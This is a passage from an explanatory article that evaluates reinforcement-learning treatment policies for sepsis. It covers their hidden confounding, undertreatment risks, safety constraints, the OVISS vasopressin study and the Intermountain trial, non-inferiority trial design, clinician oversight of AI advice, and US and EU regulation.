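The test revealed a flaw that the usual measures missed, but the explanation for it is unproven. Ren and Liao had no labels for comfort care, so they couldn't remove those patients and see whether the pattern disappeared. Some of the altered patient records are also medically implausible because they combine an extreme lactate with otherwise unchanged measurements. A network may respond erratically to inputs unlike its training data. The paper's abstract states that MedDT reduces vasopressors as lactate rises, but this test combined fluid and vasopressor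 doses into one number. The result also comes from a single training run of each network.

An undertreating policy can easily pass the test. HCT-RL's treatment rose by only about 10% over the whole range of lactate, but its rank correlation was a perfect +1.00 because that measure ignores the size of the increase. A policy that gave almost no treatment would also pass if it gave slightly more as lactate rose. Ren and Liao describe their tests as a necessary screen that does not prove patients would do better.

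### A different ward or a different decade

A policy can also fail because new patients differ from those in the records it learned from. Ren and Liao cite a 2025 study in which Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues document difficulties in moving reinforcement learning models for sepsis treatment to emergency care.

Suppose a policy decides whether to give a litre of fluid for low blood pressure, and its state doesn't include fluid given before admission. The fluid raises survival by one percentage point for patients who have already had plenty and by ten points for those who have had none. In intensive care, where 90% have already had plenty, the average benefit is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.9$ points, so a policy with a slack of two points withholds the fluid. If the same policy is used in the emergency department, where perhaps 20% have had plenty, withholding the fluid lowers survival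 by $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 10 = 8.2$ points, which is about eight extra deaths per 100 patients, compared with about two in intensive care.

A learned policy could harm patients if the records it learned from lack important information. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid lost through the skin and breath, which electronic records don't capture. A program may therefore recommend more fluid even when the doctor can see that the patient already has too much. Medical practice also changes over time, and *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* warns that evaluations based on old records may not apply to new practice.

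Ren and Liao tested their two networks on MIMIC-IV without retraining them. When blood pressure fell while heart rate and lactate rose, MedDT recommended less vasopressor than when blood pressure fell alone. On MIMIC-III, its recommendations had hardly differed between the two situations. Ren and Liao conclude that toxic mimicry gets worse in new data, but their test of how much random changes in creatinine altered the recommended doses gives little support for this. MedDT's sensitivity rose from 0.058 to 0.10 in the run they plotted, but the average over five runs rose only from 0.060 to 0.062. MIMIC-IV also comes from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III and overlaps with it in time, so testing on it provides little evidence of how the networks would behave at another hospital.

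As a precaution, a hospital could test a policy on its own records before using it. This would reveal patients and doses unlike those in the training data, but not the effect of fluid given earlier that the hospital's records also omit.

### Patients whom staff measured or treated less

Errors in the records may affect some groups of patients more than others. Ren and Liao point out that end-of-life decisions vary across racial, ethnic and socioeconomic groups. If doctors withdrew treatment more often from one group, a program that copied them could undertreat later patients from that group. Ren and Liao did not test this, and Fatemi and colleagues did not examine how their flags depended on demographic information. The concern is therefore based on known disparities in care and on how the methods work, not on measured harm.

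Unequal measurement is one possible cause. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 120 had a high lactate and doctors' tests found 68 of them. Suppose staff order half as many tests in a second, equally ill group and find 34. A policy that treats only a recorded high lactate would miss 52 patients in the first group and 86 in the second.

A policy that stays close to doctors' past practice can turn a modest difference in treatment between groups into a complete one. Suppose doctors treat 60% of severely ill patients in one group and 40% in another, for no medical reason, and the state includes enough information to tell the groups apart. A policy that always recommends the most common choice would treat every severely ill patient in the first group and none in the second.

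Researchers can look for such gaps by reporting results separately for each group, but small groups make this difficult. If a group makes up 10% of patients and the effective sample size is 50, the group's result may be based on the equivalent of about five patients. Separate results also can't show an illness that staff failed to measure.

### Fixed limits and safety tests

Some researchers put clinical limits on a policy in addition to its reward. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) describes an attempt to apply a fixed penalty whenever fluid exceeded 2,000 mL in four hours or the vasopressor dose exceeded a maximum. The penalty was the same for 3,000 mL as for slightly more than 2,000 mL, and it did not vary with individual tolerance, although the safe vasopressor dose may be zero for some patients. A maximum dose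 also cannot prevent undertreatment, because a policy that gives nothing never exceeds it.

A limit on the patient's condition can protect the patient if it is strict enough. Wang and colleagues combined a lactate limit of 8.5 mmol/L with a penalty on vasopressor use. In *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the cost for high lactate starts at 2.0 mmol/L and reaches its maximum at 6.0. A patient with a lactate of 8 would therefore incur the full cost in the benchmark but wouldn't break Wang and colleagues' limit. Both schemes also depend on lactate being measured, which is less likely under a policy with few blood tests.

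In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazardous decisions and counted how often doctors made them and how often the AI Clinician recommended them in MIMIC-III. The team included developers of the AI Clinician.

| Hazardous decision | Decisions where it was possible | Doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor, with arterial pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 54% |
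| Maximum vasopressor dose, with pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, with low arterial pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluid, with normal arterial pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37% |

The AI Clinician made fewer hazardous decisions than doctors did, though the difference was not significant for withholding fluid from patients with low arterial and venous pressure. In total, it made about 7% fewer. After the researchers retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, it made 12% fewer than doctors did.

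That is a modest improvement, but almost 19,000 hazardous decisions remain because a penalty discourages a decision without forbidding it. A ban would remove all of them, including some that are right, since certain patients with bleeding around the brain need an unusually high blood pressure.

Festor and colleagues also report that the retrained policy's estimated value remained high, at 90, compared with 99.5 for the original policy and 0 for the doctors. On the AI Clinician's usual scale, 99.5 would mean that almost all patients survived, and 0 would mean that half of the doctors' patients died. Neither is believable, so these estimates can't show that making the policy safer reduced survival only slightly.

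The doctors' figures also raise doubts about the definitions. Patients with very low blood pressure whom doctors left untreated tended to be less ill by other measures, so some of these decisions may have been deliberate and harmless. Festor and colleagues concede that some patients at the end of life remained in the data. The tests also miss less extreme undertreatment. A policy that left every patient at a pressure of 57 would pass the first test, although the guideline's target is 65.

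### Staying within the data

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, combine clinical limits with a "guardian", a program that recognises states and actions unlike those in the records. A method that restricts only actions may still lead a patient, through a series of familiar treatments, into a condition that the data don't cover. The guarded method solves

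$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_g(\pi) \le \bar c_g, \quad V_{c_j}(\pi) \le \bar c_j$$

where $V_r$ is the expected total reward, $V_g$ is the expected discounted number of steps outside the data, and each $V_{c_j}$ is the expected total cost of breaking safety limit $j$. The limits require an oxygen saturation of at least 92% and a urine output of at least 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour.

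The researchers tested the method on 18,923 stays from MIMIC-III. With the clinical limits but no guardian, the policy hardly ever chose the same treatment as the doctors. The guardian raised agreement to 55%. The guarded policy had an estimated mortality of 1.4%, compared with 6.3% under standard care. It is hard to believe that adjusting two familiar treatments would cut deaths by 78%, and the estimate comes from records alone. The higher agreement is more convincing evidence that the guardian works.

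Yan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy is safe and nearly as good as the best policy that meets the limits. The proof requires enough data and an accurate model of how patients respond within the familiar region. Hidden confounding makes that model inaccurate without triggering the guardian, because both treating and not treating can be common in the records. The limits also apply to averages over patients, so a few patients could spend a long time below them. Oxygen saturation is itself an imperfect safeguard, because the fingertip sensors that measure it tend to read too high in patients with darker skin.

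The guardian works only while the program is learning and doesn't check the policy's advice at the bedside, so the policy could still give a confident recommendation for a patient unlike anyone in the records.

### Abstaining when data are thin

A system can instead decline to give advice when it has too little evidence. In the case of the woman recovering from heart surgery, all six patients given the larger doses survived, but the 95% interval for the true survival rate goes as low as 54%. A cautious rule might recommend an unusual treatment only if the lower end of that treatment's 95% interval is above the 92% survival seen with the common one. Such a rule would have given no advice in her case, and would have needed at least 44 patients, all of them survivors, before recommending the larger doses.

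A system designed to recommend few interventions needs separate messages for "do not treat" and "no recommendation", because a doctor could easily take the absence of a recommendation to mean that the patient needs no treatment. Ji and colleagues mention in a footnote that the AI Clinician's policy defaulted to no treatment if every action in a state occurred fewer than five times. This default turns a lack of evidence into advice to withhold fluid and vasopressors, possibly from patients with rare and severe conditions.

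Another option is to fall back on treatments that doctors commonly use. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) describes a method that avoids sepsis treatments doctors never or rarely gave, though it can't detect a harmful treatment that they gave often.

Abstention has the same weakness, since plenty of data can support a confounded recommendation. It would also leave doctors without advice most often for unusual patients and for groups with few records. If the system makes no recommendation for most of the sickest patients, its safety record will mainly reflect patients who were in little danger.

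## From records to the bedside: trials, clinicians and regulators

Otten, Jagesar and colleagues (2024), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?*, searched for evidence that learned policies had helped intensive care patients. They screened 1,033 articles and kept 18 journal articles and 18 conference papers. Thirty developed models and six validated them. All 36 reported that the learned policy did better than clinicians, but they based the comparison on past records, and none showed that using a policy had improved patients' outcomes. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as high throughout, mainly because of how researchers had evaluated the policies.

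Thirty-six wins and no losses suggests that either the comparison is too easy to win or researchers don't publish their failures. The search ended in March 2022, but *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026), which reviews work up to 2025, still describes prospective evaluations as scarce. For one drug, vasopressin, a large randomised trial has now tested the general direction of a learned rule's advice, though not the rule itself.

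### A learned rule for vasopressin

Vasopressin is a hormone that narrows blood vessels. Doctors add it when norepinephrine alone doesn't raise a patient's blood pressure enough, but they disagree about how long to wait. The 2021 international guideline noted that some doctors start it when norepinephrine reaches 0.25 to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and left the choice open.

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study), tried to learn from records when best to start vasopressin in patients with septic shock who were already receiving norepinephrine. They learned a rule from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. They tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States, whose records came from MIMIC-IV, eICU and Pittsburgh.

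Each hour, for up to 120 hours after shock began, the rule indicates whether to start vasopressin. The state includes vital signs, laboratory results, the norepinephrine dose, and the fluid given so far. The reward combines death in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, organ failure and norepinephrine dose, and the discount factor is 0.99 per hour. The table compares the rule with the doctors' decisions for the 10,217 outside patients.

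| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ-failure (SOFA) score at the start | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule starts vasopressin only slightly earlier, but in almost three times as many patients. The reward may partly explain this. Vasopressin raises blood pressure and allows staff to lower the norepinephrine dose, and both effects can increase the reward even if the drug saves no lives. The reward has no term for the burden of a second infusion.

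The rule's average reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% interval 15 to 52). The difference was 15 points among the Californian test patients alone (interval −48 to 129). The researchers also compared hours in which the doctors' decision matched the rule with hours in which it didn't, weighting the data to adjust for measured differences between patients. Agreement was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91) and less than half the odds of needing dialysis.

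About 41% of the outside patients died. If the odds ratio applied to whole stays, mortality would fall to about 36%, or five fewer deaths per 100 patients, which would be remarkable for a drug already in common use. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide to such studies for clinicians, notes that earlier trials of vasopressin and similar drugs suggest a much smaller effect on mortality, if any (relative risk 0.95, interval 0.87 to 1.04).

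### How fragile the association was

The rule recommended vasopressin for 8,884 of the outside patients. Doctors gave the drug at some point to 2,362 of these patients but started it in the recommended hour for only 338, under 4% of the 8,884. The comparison therefore provides little direct evidence about starting vasopressin when the rule recommends it.

The result also weakened when the researchers changed the set-up. With a discount factor of 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91, and its interval included 1, which means no effect. With two-hour steps, or with equal weight on each part of the reward, the results were no longer statistically significant. Each change produces a somewhat different rule, so these results don't contradict the main one. But nothing about septic shock makes one-hour steps more correct than two-hour steps.

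Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46 for possible hidden confounding. Because death was common in these patients, the usual approximation converts the odds ratio to a relative risk by taking its square root, $\sqrt{0.81} = 0.90$. With $RR = 1/0.90 = 1.11$,

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)} = 1.11 + \sqrt{1.11 \times 0.11} \approx 1.46$$

A hidden factor that made both death and disagreement with the rule 46% more likely could account for the whole association. One that made both 27% more likely would be enough to move the end of the interval to no effect. The records didn't include the source of the infection or how quickly it was treated with surgery or antibiotics. An untreated abscess could easily have effects of that size.

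The researchers also ran two checks for bias. First, they tested whether agreement with the rule predicted death in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered time block, which no treatment could influence, and found no association. This is a weak test, because severe illness affects whether a patient dies but not whether the block is odd or even. Second, they tested a deliberately crude rule that starts vasopressin in every patient two hours after shock begins, and found no association with lower mortality (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30).

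Of the alternatives, only that crude rule started the drug early in everyone. The study compared practice with three simple clinical rules, which start the drug when lactate is above 4, when the norepinephrine dose is above 0.7, or when blood pressure is low at least 12 hours after onset. All three did worse than the doctors. They would typically start the drug in sicker patients than the learned rule does, so the learned rule's advantage over them isn't evidence that doctors need a learned rule instead of a lower threshold.

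### The Intermountain trial

Intermountain Health, which runs hospitals in Utah and Idaho, tested a lower threshold directly in a trial described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) ... Trial* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025). The trial compared starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute with waiting until it reaches 0.4. For a patient weighing 80 kg, the thresholds are 8 and 32 micrograms per minute.

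The trial randomised hospitals instead of individual patients. A computer chose each of the 13 hospitals' starting strategy, and the hospitals then switched every month. Patients stayed with the strategy in force when they first received a vasopressor for septic shock. This design suits a decision that depends on ward routine, since nurses don't have to follow two thresholds for patients in neighbouring beds. Frequent switching also prevents differences between hospitals or seasons from looking like an effect of the drug.

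In the electronic record, doctors could order norepinephrine and vasopressin together, and the vasopressin order specified the dose at which the nurse should start. If a doctor ordered another vasopressor without vasopressin, a pop-up gave the option to add it. Doctors could still start vasopressin at another dose or not at all.

According to Europa Press's report of the results (October 2026), 3,959 adults enrolled between February 2024 and July 2025. Survival over 28 days, time in hospital and other measures of recovery did not differ significantly between the two strategies. Slightly more patients in the early group developed cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too weakly, but this had no significant effect on the outcomes that matter most to patients. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) likewise reports that earlier vasopressin improved neither mortality nor other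 outcomes.

The trial was large enough to detect a benefit of the size that OVISS suggested. Peltan and colleagues planned for about 2,050 patients, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%, but enrolled nearly twice as many. With 33% mortality and two groups of about 1,980, the 95% interval for the difference would extend roughly three percentage points either side of the estimate, or slightly more after allowing for similarities between patients in the same hospital. The trial could therefore still have missed a benefit of one or two percentage points.

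The two strategies also led to the same treatment for many patients. Peltan and colleagues expected about 30% never to reach the lower threshold, in which case neither strategy calls for vasopressin. A patient whose dose passes both thresholds, 0.1 and 0.4, within the same hour gets vasopressin at nearly the same time under either strategy. The comparison depends on patients whose dose stays between the thresholds for a while, and on how often their doctors followed the assigned strategy. If 70% of patients could be affected, an overall difference of three points would mean a difference of about 4.3 points among them.

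### What the trial implies for the learned rule

The Intermountain trial tested when to start vasopressin, not the learned rule. A quarter of the rule's recommended starts came at norepinephrine doses below 0.08 and a quarter at doses above 0.45, so neither of the trial's thresholds approximates it. Early vasopressin could in principle help some patients and harm others, and a rule that distinguished between them could save lives even if starting early had no effect on average.

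But a rule that recommends the drug for 87% of patients can't be very selective about who gets it. It differs from practice mostly in treating more people at lower doses of norepinephrine, which the early strategy in the trial also did. The trial therefore makes it less likely that following the rule would lower mortality by close to five points. Only a randomised trial of the rule could settle the question.

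After OVISS appeared, a critical care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* did not think the study showed that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than clinicians. The physician did accept that patients do better when vasopressin starts earlier, but that view has held up less well than the doubt about reinforcement learning.

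Like OVISS, other studies of past records had favoured starting vasopressin earlier. Rimawi's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* reports that, in observational data, the odds of death were nearly twice as high when doctors started vasopressin at 28 micrograms of norepinephrine per minute rather than at 9. For an 80 kg patient, those doses are close to the two thresholds in the trial. A trial of 3,959 people would have been unlikely to miss a true effect of that size. Confounding by indication is the more plausible explanation, since a patient who needs 28 micrograms is usually much sicker than one who needs 9. *Early Vasopressin Administration in Septic Shock* reports that early vasopressin was associated with lower mortality and about one day less in intensive care across several observational studies, while trials found no significant difference in length of stay.

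Even a sensible protocol can look better than it is when researchers compare patients whose care followed it with patients whose care didn't. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol called for vasopressin only at norepinephrine doses of 0.25 or more. Mortality was 30.6% among the 98 patients whose treatment followed the protocol and 52.6% among the other 57.

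Going by the reported percentages, 19 of those 57 received vasopressin too early, and 38 reached the dose but never received it. Of the 98 whose care followed the protocol, 35 received vasopressin on reaching the dose and 63 never reached it. So at least two thirds of the group with higher mortality had severe shock by the protocol's own measure, compared with about a third of the other group. The protocol was easiest to follow for patients who didn't become very ill. After adjustment for organ failure and other signs of severity, departing from the protocol was still associated with higher odds of death (odds ratio 2.27, interval 1.08 to 4.85). According to the paper, confounding may remain and the result doesn't establish cause.

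The trial is encouraging for anyone who wants fewer interventions. Waiting for the higher threshold spares some patients a second vasopressor, and Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, concludes that doctors can safely wait. He may well be right, but the trial was designed to test whether starting early saves lives, and finding no such benefit is not quite the same as showing that waiting is safe.

### Less fluid, more vasopressor

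A policy can also reduce one treatment by increasing another, as the AI Clinician did with fluids and vasopressors. *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (ARISE FLUIDS Investigators, 2026) reports a trial of a similar exchange in 1,000 adults who came to emergency departments with septic shock. The investigators randomly assigned 499 to restricted fluids with early vasopressors and 501 to more fluid with later vasopressors, for six to 24 hours.

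ReachMD reports an estimated difference of 0.0 days in the main outcome, the number of days alive and out of hospital by day 90. Fluid in the lungs was less common with restricted fluids, affecting 0.6% of patients (about three people) compared with 5.0% (about 25). That is a real advantage, but in comments collected by McMaster Optimal Aging, clinicians say early vasopressors may commit a patient to intensive care who could otherwise have gone to an ordinary ward. More patients also died in the vasopressor group, though the difference was not statistically significant.

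Whether the restricted strategy counts as less treatment depends on how one weighs litres of fluid, infusions and intensive care beds. The trial does not support the idea that giving less fluid and more vasopressor improves outcomes for the average patient, though it did not test the AI Clinician.

### Silent running, then advice

Zhao sorts the evidence for a healthcare policy into six levels. The lowest is a check that the states, actions and rewards make clinical sense. The next three cover whether past records can support the comparison, how the policy scores on several estimators, and whether the score holds up when patients, rewards and assumptions change. The fifth level is prospective study, and the sixth is monitoring after launch. Almost all the research on learned ICU policies falls within the first four levels.

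A prospective study can begin with silent running, in which the program makes recommendations from live data but nobody treating the patient sees them. This exposes problems that are not visible in stored records. In a finished record, a lactate result appears at the time of the blood draw, but on the ward it arrives only after the laboratory has processed the sample. Dose changes may also reach the record late. A policy tested on finished records may therefore lack its most important inputs when it makes decisions on the ward.

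Silent running also produces a list of disagreements for doctors to review. Suppose the policy would have withheld a vasopressor in 200 cases where doctors gave one, and reviewers judge none of its recommendations dangerous. The true rate of dangerous advice in such cases could still be as high as 1.5%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing no examples in 200. Silent running also can't show what would have happened without the drug, which is the main question for a policy meant to treat less, because all 200 patients received it.

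At the next stage, doctors see the advice and decide whether to follow it. Zhao points out that researchers are now testing a joint policy of program and doctor. This policy depends on how the screen presents the advice, how busy the doctor is and how easily she can override it. A study should record every override and how long the doctor took to respond. It should also specify beforehand how to analyse overrides, since leaving those patients out would remove the cases where the advice looked worst.

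Randomised trials come next, and the vasopressin research shows that hospitals can run them within ordinary care. Besides the Intermountain trial, FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a Cleveland Clinic pilot, planned for 300 patients, in which decision-support software in the health record assigns each patient to early or standard vasopressin. Similar software could assign patients to a learned policy or to usual care.

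Monitoring has to continue after launch because the policy changes the data. If doctors mostly follow its advice, later records will contain fewer patients treated any other way, so retraining on those records will tend to confirm what the policy already does. Zhao recommends tracking actions, outcomes, overrides and data quality, with a review or a return to earlier practice if any of them shifts materially.

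### Why treating less needs a non-inferiority trial

Most trials test whether a new treatment is better, but the usual claim for these policies is that patients will do about as well with fewer interventions. A trial designed to show superiority can't establish this, because a small or badly run trial will often find no significant difference even when one exists.

Suppose a hospital randomises 400 patients. Under usual care, 60 of 200 die (30%), and under the sparing policy, 66 of 200 die (33%). The difference is far from statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 6 fewer to 12 more deaths per 100 patients, so the result is compatible with a large increase in deaths.

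A non-inferiority trial sets a margin $M$, the largest increase in mortality that would be acceptable in return for less treatment. The policy passes only if the upper end of the 95% interval for

$$p_{\text{policy}} - p_{\text{usual}}$$

is below $M$, where each $p$ is the mortality in one group. A small trial now counts against the policy, because its interval is wide. If the two strategies are truly equal and mortality is $p$ in both, the number of patients each group needs for an 80% chance of passing is about

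$$n = \frac{2\,p(1-p)\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{M^2}$$

With 30% mortality, this gives:

| Margin (extra deaths per 100 patients) | Patients in the whole trial |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2,600 |
| 3 | 7,300 |
| 2 | 16,500 |
| 1 | 66,000 |

By this formula, a trial the size of Intermountain's could reliably confirm a margin of about four points. Confirming a margin of two points would take more than 50 similar hospitals over the same period, which would be expensive but not unreasonable for a trial that collects its data from routine records.

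Researchers have to fix the margin before they see the results, because the results could sway their choice. An interval ending at 3.8 points, for example, could make a margin of four seem reasonable when they would have chosen three beforehand. They also have to justify the margin by what patients gain. Two extra deaths in 100 would be far too many for a policy that saves a few blood tests. The trial therefore has to show separately that the policy reduces interventions, because otherwise there is no known benefit to justify the risk.

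The margin resembles the total loss $\varepsilon$, but the total loss compares a policy with the best possible one, which nobody can observe, while a trial compares it with what doctors do now. If doctors overtreat, a policy that treats less might do worse than the best possible one and still do better than usual care.

Non-adherence is a particular danger in non-inferiority trials because it helps the policy pass. In a superiority trial, doctors who ignore the assigned strategy make a real benefit harder to detect, so researchers have a strong reason to prevent it. If following a policy fully would raise mortality by six points, but doctors follow it for only a third of patients, a non-inferiority trial will find an increase of about two points. A report of non-inferiority should therefore show how much treatment each group actually received.

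The choice of outcome can also hide harm. Measuring days alive and out of hospital would allow a smaller trial than measuring mortality, but shorter stays among survivors may offset extra deaths. Counts of treatment-free days also have to account for deaths. When counting days without dialysis, Peltan and colleagues give anyone who dies within 28 days a score of −1, which is lower than the score for a survivor who needs dialysis throughout.

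### Doctors as the safeguard

Researchers often describe learned policies as advice to a doctor, who makes the final decision. That protects patients only if doctors reject bad advice more often than good advice. Myura Nagendran and colleagues, including Matthieu Komorowski, who co-developed the AI Clinician, tested how intensive care doctors respond to such advice.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 doctors each chose doses of two drugs for 16 patient cases shown on a computer. Some cases came with no extra information, some with the doses other doctors had prescribed, some with an AI suggestion, and some with an AI suggestion and an explanation of which patient features had influenced it. The AI suggestions shifted the prescriptions significantly, but adding the explanation made no further difference. Neither the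 doctors' experience nor their attitude to AI predicted how much the suggestions influenced them. Doctors who called the explanations useful were no more likely to have acted on them.

The following year, in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*, the team put 19 intensive care doctors in a simulation suite and recorded where they looked. The doctors prescribed before and after seeing the AI's recommendation. They gave unsafe recommendations more attention than safe ones, which is reassuring. But they didn't look noticeably longer at any of the four kinds of explanation when the advice was unsafe, so the explanations probably did little to help them work out what was wrong.

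Both experiments were simulations, and the second was small. Doctors on a real ward have more at stake, but also less time and more interruptions. The doctors in the experiments could also see a specific dose and judge whether it looked wrong. A policy that treats less will often err by recommending no treatment, which doctors can overlook more easily than an alarming dose.

Suppose a policy gives 1,000 recommendations to withhold treatment, of which 50 are unsafe. If doctors follow 90% of all recommendations, safe or not, they will follow 45 unsafe ones. If they catch half of the unsafe ones, they will still follow 25. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch unsafe advice therefore needs to measure how much they catch, for instance by including recommendations known to be unsafe in simulations before the system goes live.

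Explanations may even make confounded advice more convincing. Kalimouttou and colleagues found that the most important inputs to their vasopressin rule were the time since shock began, organ failure, norepinephrine dose and lactate. Any intensive care doctor would find that list sensible, but it only describes what the rule responds to and is not evidence that following the rule would help the patient.

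### Rules in the United States and the European Union

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
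- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

A neural network that gives hourly vasopressor advice would probably fail the last condition, and might fail the first if it uses data from the bedside monitor. A short policy that doctors can read in full, like the 19 decision regions of Zhang and colleagues, would have a better chance of meeting the last condition. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA also warned that people are more likely to defer to software when they have little time to decide, as is often the case in intensive care. The agency revised that guidance in January 2026, but the four conditions are in the statute and did not change.

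Software outside the exemption generally needs FDA authorisation before sale. This doesn't always require a randomised trial, and many devices are authorised because they are similar enough to an existing one. Authorisation alone therefore doesn't prove that patients live longer or need less treatment.

In the European Union, medical device law already covers software that informs treatment decisions, and puts it in the strictest class if a wrong decision could cause death. The AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that an independent body has to assess, which would include a policy for vasopressors. Developers of these "high-risk" systems must manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable and representative data, keep logs, and document how accurate and robust the system is. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes overriding it and staying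 aware of the tendency to trust it too much.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Neither the American nor the European rules specify how much lower survival may be under a policy that intervenes less, so developers have to propose a margin and defend it.
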